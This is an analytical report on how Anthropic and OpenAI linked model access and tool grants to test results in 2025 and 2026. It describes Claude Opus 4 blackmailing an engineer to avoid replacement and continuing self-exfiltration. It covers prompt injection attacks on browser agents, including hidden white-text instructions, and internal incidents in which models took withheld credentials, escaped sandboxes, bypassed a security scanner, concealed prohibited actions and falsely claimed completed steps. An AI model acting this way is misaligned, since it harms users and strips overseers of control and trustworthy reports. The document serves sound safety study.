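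But Anthropic stated that it had no results from Apollo's evaluations on the final model, so the group that raised the concern had not confirmed that it was fixed. Anthropic believed that the model's behaviour was now roughly in line with other deployed models, based on its own automated audits and on scenarios similar to Apollo's. Those audits are real evidence, and Anthropic knows the model better than any outsider, but it was judging its own work while preparing to launch the model.

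Anthropic conceded that the defect did not explain all of the behaviour, which makes the missing retest more serious. Without repeating the same tests, nobody could say how much of the unexplained behaviour had survived the retraining. An obvious fault can also hide subtler ones, because testers who see a model scheme whenever its prompt invites it to have trouble telling what else would make it scheme. A second round of tests by Apollo could have shown what problems remained once the obvious one was gone.

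The role of the system prompt also offers limited reassurance, because customers who build on Anthropic's API write their own system prompts, and some of them will demand results at any cost without meaning harm. Apollo's toy company names made its scenarios artificial, but overbearing instructions are normal in offices.

Apollo had also advised against deploying the snapshot internally. Anthropic's published reply discussed how the final model would behave but did not address what access the snapshot had inside the company. The decision not to release the snapshot was consistent with Apollo's advice on public release, but does not show whether Anthropic followed the advice on internal deployment.

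### What the released model still did

Some of the worst conduct in the system card came from the released model, so repairing the snapshot did not eliminate it. In the best-known test, Anthropic asked Opus 4 to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to the company's emails. The model could learn from them that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. The system prompt instructed the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

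Even when the emails said that the new system shared its values and was more capable, Opus 4 threatened in 84% of runs to reveal the affair unless the engineer stopped the replacement. The rate was higher if the new system seemed to have different values, and earlier Claude models blackmailed less often. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) added that the model tried less drastic measures first. Anthropic also observed that the model strongly preferred ethical means, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers, but had designed the scenario to leave only blackmail or acceptance.

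The 84% is therefore the rate in a scenario designed to elicit blackmail, not an estimate of how often Opus 4 would blackmail anyone in ordinary use. Anthropic called such extreme actions rare and difficult to elicit, but acknowledged that they were more common than in earlier models. Models from other developers later behaved similarly in such scenarios, so the result is a poor reason to single out Opus 4. That similarity gives little reason to be less careful about giving models access to company email.

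Other findings depend more directly on tools. If Opus 4 believed it had already copied itself out of Anthropic's servers, it would generally keep trying to operate independently. Anthropic added targeted training against this only very late, and wrote that the behaviour was "still largely present in the final model." Anthropic relied instead on its security to prevent copying, and on evidence that models rarely start such attempts themselves.

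Given a command line and an instruction such as "take initiative", the model also frequently took drastic action against users it believed to be doing serious wrong, such as locking them out of systems or emailing the press and the police in bulk. Anthropic thought that such whistleblowing might be appropriate in principle, but that it could go wrong if the model had incomplete or misleading information. It advised customers to be careful with instructions of this kind. Tools make a false suspicion more harmful, because a model with an email account can send an accusation to a newspaper instead of only insulting the user in a chat.

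### Which safeguards answered which finding

Anthropic launched Opus 4 with several new ways for the model to act. Programmers could let it run Python code in a sandbox and connect it to outside services that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to tools. Opus 4 could also search the web while reasoning, and Anthropic made its coding agent, Claude Code, generally available.

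Anthropic said it released Opus 4 despite concerning behaviour "along many dimensions" because "we don't believe that these concerns constitute a major new risk." It had found no consistent hidden goals, and the model generally preferred safe behaviour and was poor at pursuing harmful aims by itself. When Anthropic told Opus 4 to do something harmful in secret during an ordinary task, the model consistently failed to hide it from a monitor. Anthropic's reason concerns the model's conduct, unlike OpenAI's stated reason for releasing o3.

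The most prominent new protections at the launch were those of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of safeguards and security controls than Anthropic had used for earlier models. Anthropic adopted ASL-3 because it could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the company's threshold for helping people develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. That reason would have applied even if Opus 4 had never deceived anyone. The new safeguards focused on biology, and they blocked every harmful response when Anthropic's staff reran their biology prompts with the safeguards on.

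| What testers observed | What Anthropic did | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Possible help with weapons | Adopted ASL-3 protections | Safeguards |
| Obedience to harmful system prompts | Restored missing data and revised the training | The model |
| Carrying on with an escape already under way | Added late training, with limited effect, and relied on security | The model, slightly |
| Blackmail when facing replacement | Disclosed it and judged it rare outside the test | Nothing visible |
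| Drastic action with a command line | Warned customers about certain instructions | Advice only |
| Falling for prompt injection | Trained the model to resist and added detectors that can halt it | The model and safeguards |

The first row is somewhat relevant to the third, since better security against theft also makes it harder for a model to send out a copy of itself. The last row is the clearest case of safeguards designed for tool use. In about 600 scenarios, they raised the share of prompt injection attacks that Opus 4 withstood from 71% to 89%. They protect against outsiders who hijack the model, but would do little about a model that misbehaves without an attacker.

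Apollo's warning may have contributed to the retraining, but Anthropic had also noticed the problem itself, so Apollo cannot take sole credit. No tool feature visibly changed because of the warning. Anthropic did acknowledge that Opus 4 was more capable than earlier models and would probably have "more powerful affordances", which implied some increase in risk, and it promised to keep tracking the issue.

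### A narrower launch was possible

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day as Opus 4, and Sonnet 4 appeared much better aligned on the tests Anthropic ran on both. Anthropic could have offered the connector with Sonnet 4 first and added it to Opus 4 once Apollo had repeated its tests. But Anthropic had run most of its conduct tests only on Opus 4. Sonnet 4's responses also more often included remarks that a scenario seemed fictional, so some of its better score may have come from recognising the tests.

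As with the ChatGPT plugins, programmers could have built the same connections themselves, so withholding the connector would have slowed careless customers more than determined ones. That still has some value when the danger is a model that acts rashly on loosely worded instructions, because the customers most likely to write such instructions often take the easiest route to a tool.

After the launch, Anthropic could respond to harmful use by individual customers without withdrawing the whole model. In the system card, it listed removing a customer's access to computer use, in which Claude operates a desktop, as a possible response to violations of its usage policy. It had published no comparable rule for misconduct by the model itself, such as a rate of unauthorised actions at which it would switch a tool off.

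Later in 2025, Anthropic (2025) published a pilot risk report that covered Opus 4 and described how the company monitored its own use of models, including automatic review of Claude Code sessions after the fact and monitoring of pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. These safeguards apply to a model that already has access to its developer's systems. Apollo's advice had covered that setting, but Anthropic's reply to it had not.

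## Browser agents, 2025 to 2026: letting a measured failure rate set the rollout

When OpenAI released o3 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, neither company visibly connected the misconduct in tests to any particular tool. Both came closer in the summer of 2025 with browser agents, which click, type and fill in forms on websites for a user. Each company tested its model while it controlled a browser and counted how often it failed. Anthropic also published new failure rates on some of the occasions when it gave more people access.

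### Why a browser is a special grant

A browser agent reads pages that anyone may have written, which exposes it to prompt injection. Attackers have a reason to try this because the agent works inside accounts the user has already logged in to.

Suppose a user asks an agent to open a recipe and put the ingredients in a supermarket basket. Whoever wrote the page has added a line, in white text on a white background, telling AI assistants to include twelve jars of a certain honey. The user can't see the line, but the agent receives it with the rest of the page and the user's request. Nothing in the text reliably marks the recipe as information and the request as an instruction. If the model treats the hidden line as part of its task, it adds the honey, and the supermarket sees an ordinary order from a logged-in customer.

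An agent can also undo the same-origin policy, which browsers have had since 1995. The policy stops one website from reading another's data, but an agent can read both sites on the user's behalf. Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026) describes a University of Washington study of seven browsers with built-in agents. In four of them, an attacker could use an injection on one page to read another site's data through the agent. Opening a malicious page can therefore put at risk whatever else the agent can reach.

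### The Claude for Chrome pilot

On 26 August 2025 Anthropic gave 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan an extension that let Claude work in their Chrome browser. It had tested the extension on 123 prompt injection cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* reports that the attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards. In one of them, Claude deleted emails after a message posing as the user's employer asked it to and said no confirmation was necessary.

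Anthropic then added safeguards, and the rate fell to 11.2%. On a separate set of four browser-specific attack types, such as form fields that people cannot see, the rate fell from 35.7% to 0%.

Anthropic also blocked the extension from financial services, adult content and pirated content. Claude had to ask before publishing, purchasing or sharing personal data, and users could withdraw its access to any site.

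Anthropic ran its tests in an optional autonomous mode, in which Claude asks permission for fewer actions. A user who kept the default settings and read each request carefully had more protection than in these tests. Willison (2025) acknowledged that Anthropic did not recommend the autonomous mode, but still called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and found it hard to imagine when releasing such a tool would be a good idea.

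In the same tests, the computer use feature that Anthropic already offered had a higher attack success rate than the new extension with safeguards. If 11.2% justified limiting the extension to a pilot of 1,000 people, the older tool's higher rate was a reason to reconsider access to that tool too, but the announcement contains no new limit on it.

### How closely access followed the rate

Anthropic said at the start that it wanted the rates "much closer to zero" before making the extension more widely available. Its *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* list the date of each expansion in 2025, and its announcements report the rates.

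| Date | Who had access | Attack success rate published with the change |
|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers | 11.2% |
| 16 September 2025 | 10,000 Max subscribers | None in the release notes |
| 29 September 2025 | Everyone left on the Max waitlist | None in the release notes |
| 24 November 2025 | All Max subscribers | About 1%, on a different test |
| 18 December 2025 | All paid plans | None in the release notes |
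| 26 August 2026 | All paid plans, no longer as a beta | 0% to 0.3% for recent models, on a harder test |

Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* says the improvements behind the November rate "informed our decision" to open the extension to every Max subscriber. The rate came from tests with an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each environment. Anthropic added that 1% was still a meaningful risk.

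The September steps are harder to explain by the failure rate. Anthropic increased the number of users tenfold after three weeks, and the release notes for that day describe new abilities, including longer tasks that continue when the user switches tabs. Anthropic may have had better results that it did not publish, or it may have learned enough from the first thousand users.

A developer that expands access faster than it lowers the rate at which attacks succeed should expect more successful attacks in total. If each of the 1,000 pilot users had met one attack like those in the test, an 11.2% rate would have meant about 112 successful attacks. At a 1% rate, 11,200 users would face the same number. Anthropic had already reached 10,000 users in September, before it published the lower rate. This comparison is only an illustration, because the two rates come from different tests.

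Access also widened in that users had to supervise the agent less. From November, they could approve a plan and let Claude carry it out without asking again. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reported that Claude no longer needs the user's approval for every action. Instead, a classifier, a separate program that judges each action, compares what Claude is about to do with the user's request and blocks it if they do not match. Users can restore manual approval. Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* adds that Claude still asks before some costly or irreversible actions, such as making a purchase.

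Anthropic supported this change with a new test. It retired the evaluation it had developed for the pilot because none of the attacks in it succeeded against its recent models, even without the additional safeguards. The new test used stronger attacks from professional testers. Before safeguards, Anthropic reported success rates of 17.6% against Opus 4.5 and 3.8% against Opus 5. With the classifier and probes, which scan web content for likely injections, no attack succeeded against Opus 5. The rate for Fable 5, another Claude model, was 0.3%, and Anthropic checked by hand that every success was in a low-severity scenario.

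The 2026 system cards are also encouraging about prompt injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that the July card for Opus 5 showed no successful browser attacks across 129 scenarios. In September, Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in its card. But when Anthropic tested models as agents without production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests least often. A model can therefore resist hidden instructions from strangers and still become more willing to help a user who openly asks for harm.

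### ChatGPT agent and limits on functions

OpenAI had launched its own agent on 17 July 2025, a month before Anthropic's pilot. It combined a browser that could act on websites, a terminal for running code, and connections to services such as Google Drive. OpenAI expected it to reach more people than Operator, its earlier browser agent. Most of the limits OpenAI set were on what the agent could do.

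OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives separate results for different kinds of attack. In its visual browser, the agent ignored irrelevant instructions in 95% of cases, compared with 89% for its predecessor, the o3 version of Operator. But in one of the most damaging attacks, which required the agent to fetch sensitive information and then send it out, it resisted only 67% of the time, compared with 75% for Operator. These figures are for the model alone, without the filters and restrictions around it.

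Several of those restrictions would limit the damage from a successful injection:

- OpenAI disabled ChatGPT's memory at launch, so an attacker could not use the agent to extract it.
- The terminal could only fetch images, certain datasets and associated information. OpenAI had put a similar restriction on its 2023 browsing plugin, but the new agent's visual browser could complete purchases.
- When the user was logged in to something sensitive, such as email or a bank, the agent paused if the user became inactive or left the conversation.
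- OpenAI blocked certain websites associated with harmful or illegal activity.

OpenAI attributed the first three limits to the risk of prompt injection and said it might revisit them. Outside cybersecurity firms had tested the agent for injections that could steal data, and OpenAI said their work informed its evaluations. The connection between the tests and the limits is therefore plausible and fairly specific. But OpenAI did not publish a score that would have made any of the limits unnecessary, so readers cannot tell whether memory would have stayed on if, for example, the agent had resisted 90% of injections.

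OpenAI also trained the agent to ask before actions such as buying something or sending an email. In testing, the agent asked in 91% of the relevant cases, which OpenAI considered an underestimate because the test was flawed. It asked in 100% of cases before completing financial transactions and in 99.9% before sending high-stakes messages. Operator's unapproved purchase had already shown that such training can fail. The automatic pause is an independent check, but it applies only in contexts that OpenAI classed as sensitive.

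OpenAI treated the agent as "High" in biological and chemical capability as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Its earlier models had been close to that threshold, and several small improvements could together push a model over it. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, had found that the agent performed at roughly the level of o3 on tasks where searching many sources did not help, and better on tasks where it did. The tools had made the model more capable in a dangerous field, but OpenAI kept the browser and activated safeguards against biological misuse.

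SecureBio also saw that when the agent could not install or run a protein-design program, it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as genuine results from the program. o3 had done the same after similar failures. OpenAI disclosed the incident, but its list of product risks covered prompt injection, mistakes and harmful requests, with no separate entry for false reports. OpenAI tied its limits on tools more to outside attackers and accidents than to the model's dishonesty.

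### What the browser tests measured

In the browser tests, the model used the kind of tool that its developer intended to release. A developer can use the result of such a test to decide on access without first guessing how the model's behaviour will change when it gets the tool. By contrast, ARC had tested GPT-4 with different tools from the ones OpenAI was about to provide, and most of Anthropic's work on Opus 4's conduct used invented workplaces.

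That guess can be badly wrong. VentureBeat, a technology news site, compared results for Claude Opus 4.8 in a coding environment and as a browser agent. An adaptive attacker succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts in the coding environment, or 2.09% with safeguards. For the browser agent, VentureBeat's headline figure was 31% before safeguards. A developer that had tested only the coding agent would have seriously underestimated the risk of adding a browser.

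An agent that fails a test on the live web can harm someone. Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes a synthetic web of thousands of sites that the company built to test the agent in Chrome. When the agent requests a site's real address, a local program intercepts the request and returns a copy of the site. Google kept the real addresses because obviously artificial ones make a model more likely to suspect a test and behave differently.

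Most of these rates measure how well a model resists an attacker. They would not show whether a model exceeds its instructions on its own initiative, as o3 did when it raised its computing quota in Apollo's simulation. A developer could test for that by giving the model the proposed tool and counting how often it takes an unauthorised step, as OpenAI did when it counted missing confirmations.

### How low is low enough

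Neither company published a rate at which it would grant, narrow or withdraw access. Willison thought an 11.2% failure rate disqualified the product, while Anthropic thought it was acceptable for 1,000 selected users with some sites blocked. Without an agreed standard, both positions are reasonable.

A single percentage also leaves out how many times the attacker may try. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. A single attempt at a very strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, but the success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, those rates would be about 38% and 99%. The lower observed rates suggest that some targets resist repeated attacks much better than others. An average hides that difference, and an attacker can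 look for the weak targets.

Anthropic's rate of about 1% in November 2025 has the same problem. The attacker had 100 attempts per environment, but Anthropic calculated the rate as a share of the attacks the model encountered, so the chance that at least one attempt succeeds could be much higher.

Attackers also learn. In November 2025, Anthropic reported an attack success rate of about 1% for Opus 4.5. In its harder 2026 test, attacks succeeded 16.7% of the time against the same model with the strongest safeguards available in November 2025. The gap shows how much a low attack success rate can depend on which attacks the developer has collected. It does not measure a decline in security, because the later test used different settings and a different grading method.

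The zero for Opus 5 should be read with similar caution. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of the attacks users will face, zero failures in 129 independent trials would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Real attackers also do not choose their attacks at random. The Decoder noted that OpenAI had acknowledged in December that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

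These tests don't cover some attacks. *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, September 2026) describes how a malicious browser extension could manipulate several agents, including Claude in Chrome. An agent that resists every instruction hidden in a test's web pages may still be vulnerable to a malicious extension.

A useful rule would have to state the attacker's resources as well as the failure rate. For example, a developer could let the agent make purchases without confirmation only if new testers, given a fixed number of attempts, had failed to trigger an unauthorised purchase, and could restore the confirmation whenever a new attack succeeded. The permitted rate could be higher for filling a supermarket basket than for forwarding email, because the user can remove an unwanted item before paying but cannot recall a confidential message.

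## Access inside the company: Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's long-horizon model, 2026

A developer's own staff usually get a new model before any customer does. Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before it published the model's system card on 7 April. OpenAI let some of its staff use a model built for very long tasks, then paused that access because of the model's behaviour. Both companies had tested their models first, but the tests missed serious misconduct that the companies discovered only after internal use began.

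### Why internal access is a decision of its own

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assesses the harm Mythos Preview could do by acting against its developer's wishes. Staff used the model for research, model training, security and product safeguards, sometimes with little human interaction. It had no permission to manage access controls but occasionally received fairly sensitive access.

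Anthropic examined six ways a model in this position could cause lasting harm, including sabotaging safety research, hiding weaknesses in code, corrupting the training data of later models and copying itself to an outside server. The model had the opportunity to take most of the steps involved, so Anthropic could not dismiss any of the six by arguing that the model's access was too limited.

Keeping a model from the public does not reduce these risks, and it leaves outsiders with little chance of noticing them. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), by the testing organisation METR, assessed the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including unedited reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored those models.

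METR examined whether such agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not make it highly robust against security and monitoring. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls this review "the most rigorous independent assessment" so far of catastrophic risks from AI development. That may be true, but the companies kept considerable control over it. Each could redact non-public information about itself and could have withdrawn partway through without an announcement. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions. METR wants the whole industry to adopt periodic outside reviews of internal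 use, with clearer standards for disclosure.

### The 24-hour review of Mythos Preview

Anthropic had previously let staff use a new version of a model as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. Mythos Preview became so much more capable in training that the company added a step. For 24 hours, it kept the first usable version out of agentic tools such as Claude Code and allowed only a small group to test it. Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) ran about a dozen quick assessments at the same time. They examined:

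- how the model behaved in a large automated audit, including a version that suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test
- whether it could evade safeguards, or was deliberately underperforming on tests of dangerous abilities
- how much reasoning it could do without writing any of it down
- how it handled a week of real coding requests from staff, replayed under monitoring
- how it had recently behaved in training
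- whether security specialists could get it to steal cryptographic keys or its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model

The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. After research leaders reviewed the recommendation, Anthropic gave the model access to its internal tools. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* calls the new review an important detail that others had overlooked. The review is a change from 2025, when Anthropic's published reply to Apollo's warning about Claude Opus 4 did not mention internal use.

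The review found dishonesty: the model sometimes invented inputs or claimed to have completed steps that it had not, and in difficult mathematics it knowingly submitted incorrect proofs. It was also better than its predecessor at carrying out a secret side task without a monitor noticing. Anthropic granted the access, noting that the model's competence made its false claims harder to spot, though still detectable.

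Anthropic described the exercise as a "coarse go/no-go check" on the most acute risks. It is not obvious how a yes-or-no decision should account for a finding about false progress reports. Such a finding could justify a partial restriction, such as letting staff use the model but requiring them to verify its work before it changes a shared system.

### What the review missed

The worst behaviour appeared later, in monitored internal use. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all of them with early versions:

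- A member of staff asked the model to prepare some code, and it posted the result on a public page against that person's wishes.
- A researcher asked it to stop one evaluation. It stopped every similar evaluation that anyone in the company was running, despite specific warnings to be careful.
- In several cases, it got hold of credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld.
- It came across the exact answer to an estimation question by a prohibited route, then reasoned that its submission should not look too accurate.

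In a separate behavioural test, a simulated user told an early version of the model to escape from a sandbox and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model did both, then posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites without being asked. The sandbox was separate from the systems that held the model's weights, and the model did not reach any internal systems.

Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was trying to finish its tasks by unacceptable means and had no hidden goal of its own. o3 had behaved similarly when it raised its computing quota in Apollo's simulation, but these incidents involved a real company's systems.

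Anthropic admitted that it was "not aware of the level of risk" when it first deployed these versions internally. Its monitoring of training had shown loosely similar behaviour, but it was unclear how far that would carry over to real work. Across much of the training, the model tried to get round network restrictions in about 0.05% of episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. Whenever it succeeded, it used the access only for the task.

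Anthropic gave several reasons why the 24-hour review had not caught the problem. Its automated auditor has trouble simulating very long working sessions, the setting that most worried the company. A small group of testers could not produce the variety of situations that the whole staff would. The short deadline also encouraged people to look for the most blatant failures.

This was harder because the behaviour was rare. Early versions took actions they appeared to recognise as prohibited, and then tried to conceal them, in fewer than 0.001% of interactions. If the rate were exactly one in 100,000, testers would need about 300,000 independent interactions for a 95% chance of seeing a single case. A week-long review would have been better than a one-day one, but it could still have missed behaviour this rare.

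The monitoring also showed that the model was most likely to try to get round a restriction in situations such as when a task required access it did not have or a fault stopped it from working. This complicates the principle of least privilege, because limits that are too tight for the task give a persistent model more reasons to try to get round them. A developer that withholds access therefore needs restrictions that the model cannot get round, and an easy way for the model to stop and ask for more access.

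Anthropic responded by changing how it trained later versions. According to its risk report, it added training exercises that penalised the model for exceeding its permissions or its task, and for taking destructive shortcuts. Some exercises began after the misconduct had happened, so that the model would learn to admit it and avoid making things worse. The company gave no reward for finishing the task in these exercises, because such a reward might have taught the model to hide its shortcuts better.

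These exercises did not copy the settings where the incidents had occurred, so later improvement in those settings would be some evidence of a general change. Anthropic saw no severe misconduct of this kind in the final version, but that model still took reckless shortcuts when less was at stake. It also very occasionally shared confidential information with staff by putting it on web pages that outsiders could open. Anthropic then added safeguards against such transfers.

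### Why Anthropic withheld general release

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from public release largely because of its ability to attack computer systems. The model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. In outside tests, it was the first frontier model to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert an estimated ten hours or more.

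These skills help defenders as well as attackers. Anthropic therefore offered the model to a limited number of organisations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only. The company said that its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for catastrophic risks, had not required this.

The stated reason was therefore the model's capability. Anthropic responded to the misconduct with a weaker measure, urging its partners not to use the model where a reckless action could cause hard-to-reverse harm, and to be careful about leaving it unmonitored.

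Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model by almost every measure, yet thought it probably posed the greatest alignment risk of any model it had released. It compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients to more dangerous places. Staff trusted the model more than earlier ones, so they gave it more powerful access and checked on it less often. If a new model misbehaves half as often per task but staff give it three times as many tasks to do alone, incidents rise by half. Each incident may also be worse, because the model is more capable.

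Good average test results can increase risk because they can lead people to give a model more access. Anthropic's risk report rates the overall risk from misaligned actions as "very low, but higher than for previous models."

Anthropic restricted outside access mainly to guard against people who would misuse the model. The restrictions offer much less protection against a model that pursues an honest user's task recklessly. Such recklessness is most dangerous where the model has the deepest access, which was inside Anthropic. In June 2026, Anthropic released a later model in two configurations, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and again cited powerful capabilities as the reason for the arrangement.

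### OpenAI's long-horizon model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes a model designed to work by itself for very long periods. About two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing claim in geometry. The company was using the model internally, with monitoring and limited access. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying.

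In one internal evaluation, the model entered the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It developed a significantly better training method. OpenAI had instructed it to post its results only to the workplace chat service Slack, but under the contest's instructions, entrants were supposed to submit their work publicly on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model spent about an hour getting round the restrictions of its sandbox and then published the work on GitHub. Earlier models had given up on this step.

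The conflicting instructions partly excuse the model, because a hurried employee might also have followed the contest's rules. But they don't excuse breaking through a barrier meant to block outside access, since the model could have reported the conflict and waited.

On another task, the model tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model bypassed the scanner while telling the user what it was doing. OpenAI concluded that approving actions one at a time is not enough, because each step can look acceptable even when the sequence leads to something nobody would approve.

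OpenAI's existing tests had not caught these failures. The company paused the model's internal deployment but did not publish how many incidents occurred or how long the pause lasted.

### How OpenAI restored access

OpenAI changed both the model and the safeguards around it before restoring access:

1. It built new tests from the incidents. Improvement on these tests led to safer behaviour in real use.
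2. It trained the model further. OpenAI had found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and training on this skill helped the model stay within its instructions for longer.
3. It added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions, can pause the session, and alerts the user. The user can resume the work if the alarm was false.
4. It made long sessions easier for users to inspect.
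5. It replayed a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards on.
6. It restored limited access and kept monitoring.

This is a fuller repair than Anthropic described for Claude Opus 4, because OpenAI withdrew the access, made several changes, and tested them against the failures that had caused the withdrawal. The new safeguards caught considerably more misconduct in the replays. However, OpenAI gave no rates, the set of replays was small, and OpenAI acknowledged that the model would not always attempt the same action again, because of chance and imperfect reconstruction. A replay without misconduct could therefore mean that the repair worked or that the model happened to act differently.

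The monitor also depends on the user's judgement. The user knows best what the task requires but also wants it finished, so they may treat an inconvenient real alarm as a false one. A second person should decide whether to allow irreversible actions.

OpenAI disclosed three examples of misconduct that the safeguards still missed in the replays. In one, the model started a second coding agent in a less restricted mode than the job needed. In another, it explored its user's other machines without good reason, and tried and failed to enter other employees' machines. In the third, it issued a command that would have stopped every program it had permission to stop on the machine, but the command timed out before it ran.

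OpenAI judged all the missed cases to be low severity. That is reasonable for the unnecessary permissions but less convincing for the other two. The shutdown command did no damage only because of a timeout, and something else stopped the attempt to enter colleagues' machines. Both show what the model will still try, and the same attempts could do more harm if it had wider access.

By 20 July, several weeks after restoring access, OpenAI had observed no serious circumvention of its safeguards. This is encouraging, but several weeks of limited use cannot show that rare failures have stopped, and OpenAI may not have detected every failure.

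### The argument for learning from limited use

OpenAI used the episode to argue for iterative deployment, in which a company starts with limited access, learns from what goes wrong, and widens access after fixing the problems. It said that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so a developer should combine testing with limited use, close monitoring and the ability to pause.

The two companies' experience supports the first half of this argument. Real work lasts longer and varies more than a test, and it avoids the problem that a model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. Anthropic found evidence that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests. Anthropic also replayed a week of real requests during its 24-hour review and still missed the worst behaviour, so realistic prompts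 were not enough to reveal it.

Limited use reveals only the failures that the work triggers and that somebody notices. Anthropic once trained a model to add faults to code, but only after it had worked across several sessions with the same memory file. The company's alignment audit missed the problem, and its ordinary internal use at the time would not have triggered it, though its monitoring caught the harmful behaviour once it occurred. A long period without incidents under one set of tools is therefore weak evidence that granting a new tool is safe, because the new tool may create conditions that the earlier use lacked.

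"Limited" can also refer either to how many people use the model or to what the model can reach. Having fewer users reduces the chances of something going wrong, but the model can still publish a secret in a single session. To limit the damage from one failure, the company has to restrict what the model can reach. The incidents differ greatly in how much a developer could repair afterwards, as this table shows.

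| Incident | What the developer could repair | What it could not undo |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview stopped other people's evaluations | Run them again | The lost time and computing costs |
| Mythos Preview obtained withheld credentials | Replace the credentials | Anything already done with them |
| Mythos Preview posted internal code publicly | Delete the page | Copies that others had made |
| OpenAI's model published its training method | Close the submission | Other people's knowledge and use of the method |

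OpenAI closed the GitHub submission quickly, but several contestants had already seen it. Six successive record-setting entries cited it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest. OpenAI could not withdraw what its model had published by pausing the model. The harm was slight, and the other contestants benefited. If the model had published customer data or a way to attack common software, closing the page just as quickly would have been too late.

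OpenAI's lesson therefore holds only where early access is contained and its effects are reversible. Monitoring after the fact cannot ensure either. Anthropic relies heavily on automated review of its staff's sessions with Claude, and researchers read about 50 of the most suspicious sessions each week. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking this system, and the best attack strategy devised by a human escaped detection almost every time. Anthropic thought Mythos Preview was unlikely to discover and exploit such weaknesses on its own, but it acknowledged that this kind of monitoring is unsuitable for actions the company cannot recover from.

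A developer should therefore start with work whose results it can discard, such as changes to a copy of its code on machines that can't reach the public internet. It can grant access to shared systems later, with software that blocks deletion, publication or payment until a person approves. This slows useful work and would postpone some of the discoveries that make early use valuable, but the developer can find out just as well whether a model ignores restrictions when it is working on a copy.

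OpenAI's sandbox failed to contain its model. It had contained earlier models partly because they gave up, so its success with them was poor evidence that it would contain a model that kept trying for an hour. A developer has to test a sandbox against the new model before relying on it. Anthropic has begun using Mythos Preview to look for weaknesses in its sandboxes, although this would fail if the model deliberately overlooked some weaknesses. Such tests also need containment. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

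## Tests that gave models real reach, 2026

To find out how a model behaves with a tool, a tester has to give it that tool before having the results that would help to justify access. Imitation tools avoid part of this problem. The harmful tools in PropensityBench had no effect outside the test, so a model that chose them could not hurt anyone. But testing whether a model can break into a computer requires giving it working software and something real to attack.

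A test of this kind can give a model more freedom than it will have with any customer. The tester tells the model to attack something, removes the filters that would stop it, and may let it work for longer than a paying user could. METR argued in January 2025 that because models can be dangerous before public release, testing them just before release does not adequately manage the risk.

In 2023, ARC had a researcher watch GPT-4's actions and step in when necessary. Nobody can supervise tens of thousands of agents that way. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each found that models they were testing had acted against real organisations or people.

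### What OpenAI was testing

ExploitGym is a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks in which an agent has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack and retrieve hidden data as proof. OpenAI uses the results to judge how dangerous a model could be and what safeguards it needs. In July 2026, it ran the tasks on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, and on a research model it never intended to release. The research model accounted for about 95% of the agents involved in the incident, so a rule that applied only before public release would have missed most of them.

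The agents could run code and install software packages from an internal service, but they were not supposed to reach the internet. They ran without three protections that OpenAI uses in its products:

- classifiers that block high-risk cyber work
- system prompts that tell the model to stay within its task
- auto-review, in which another model checks commands that need extra permissions

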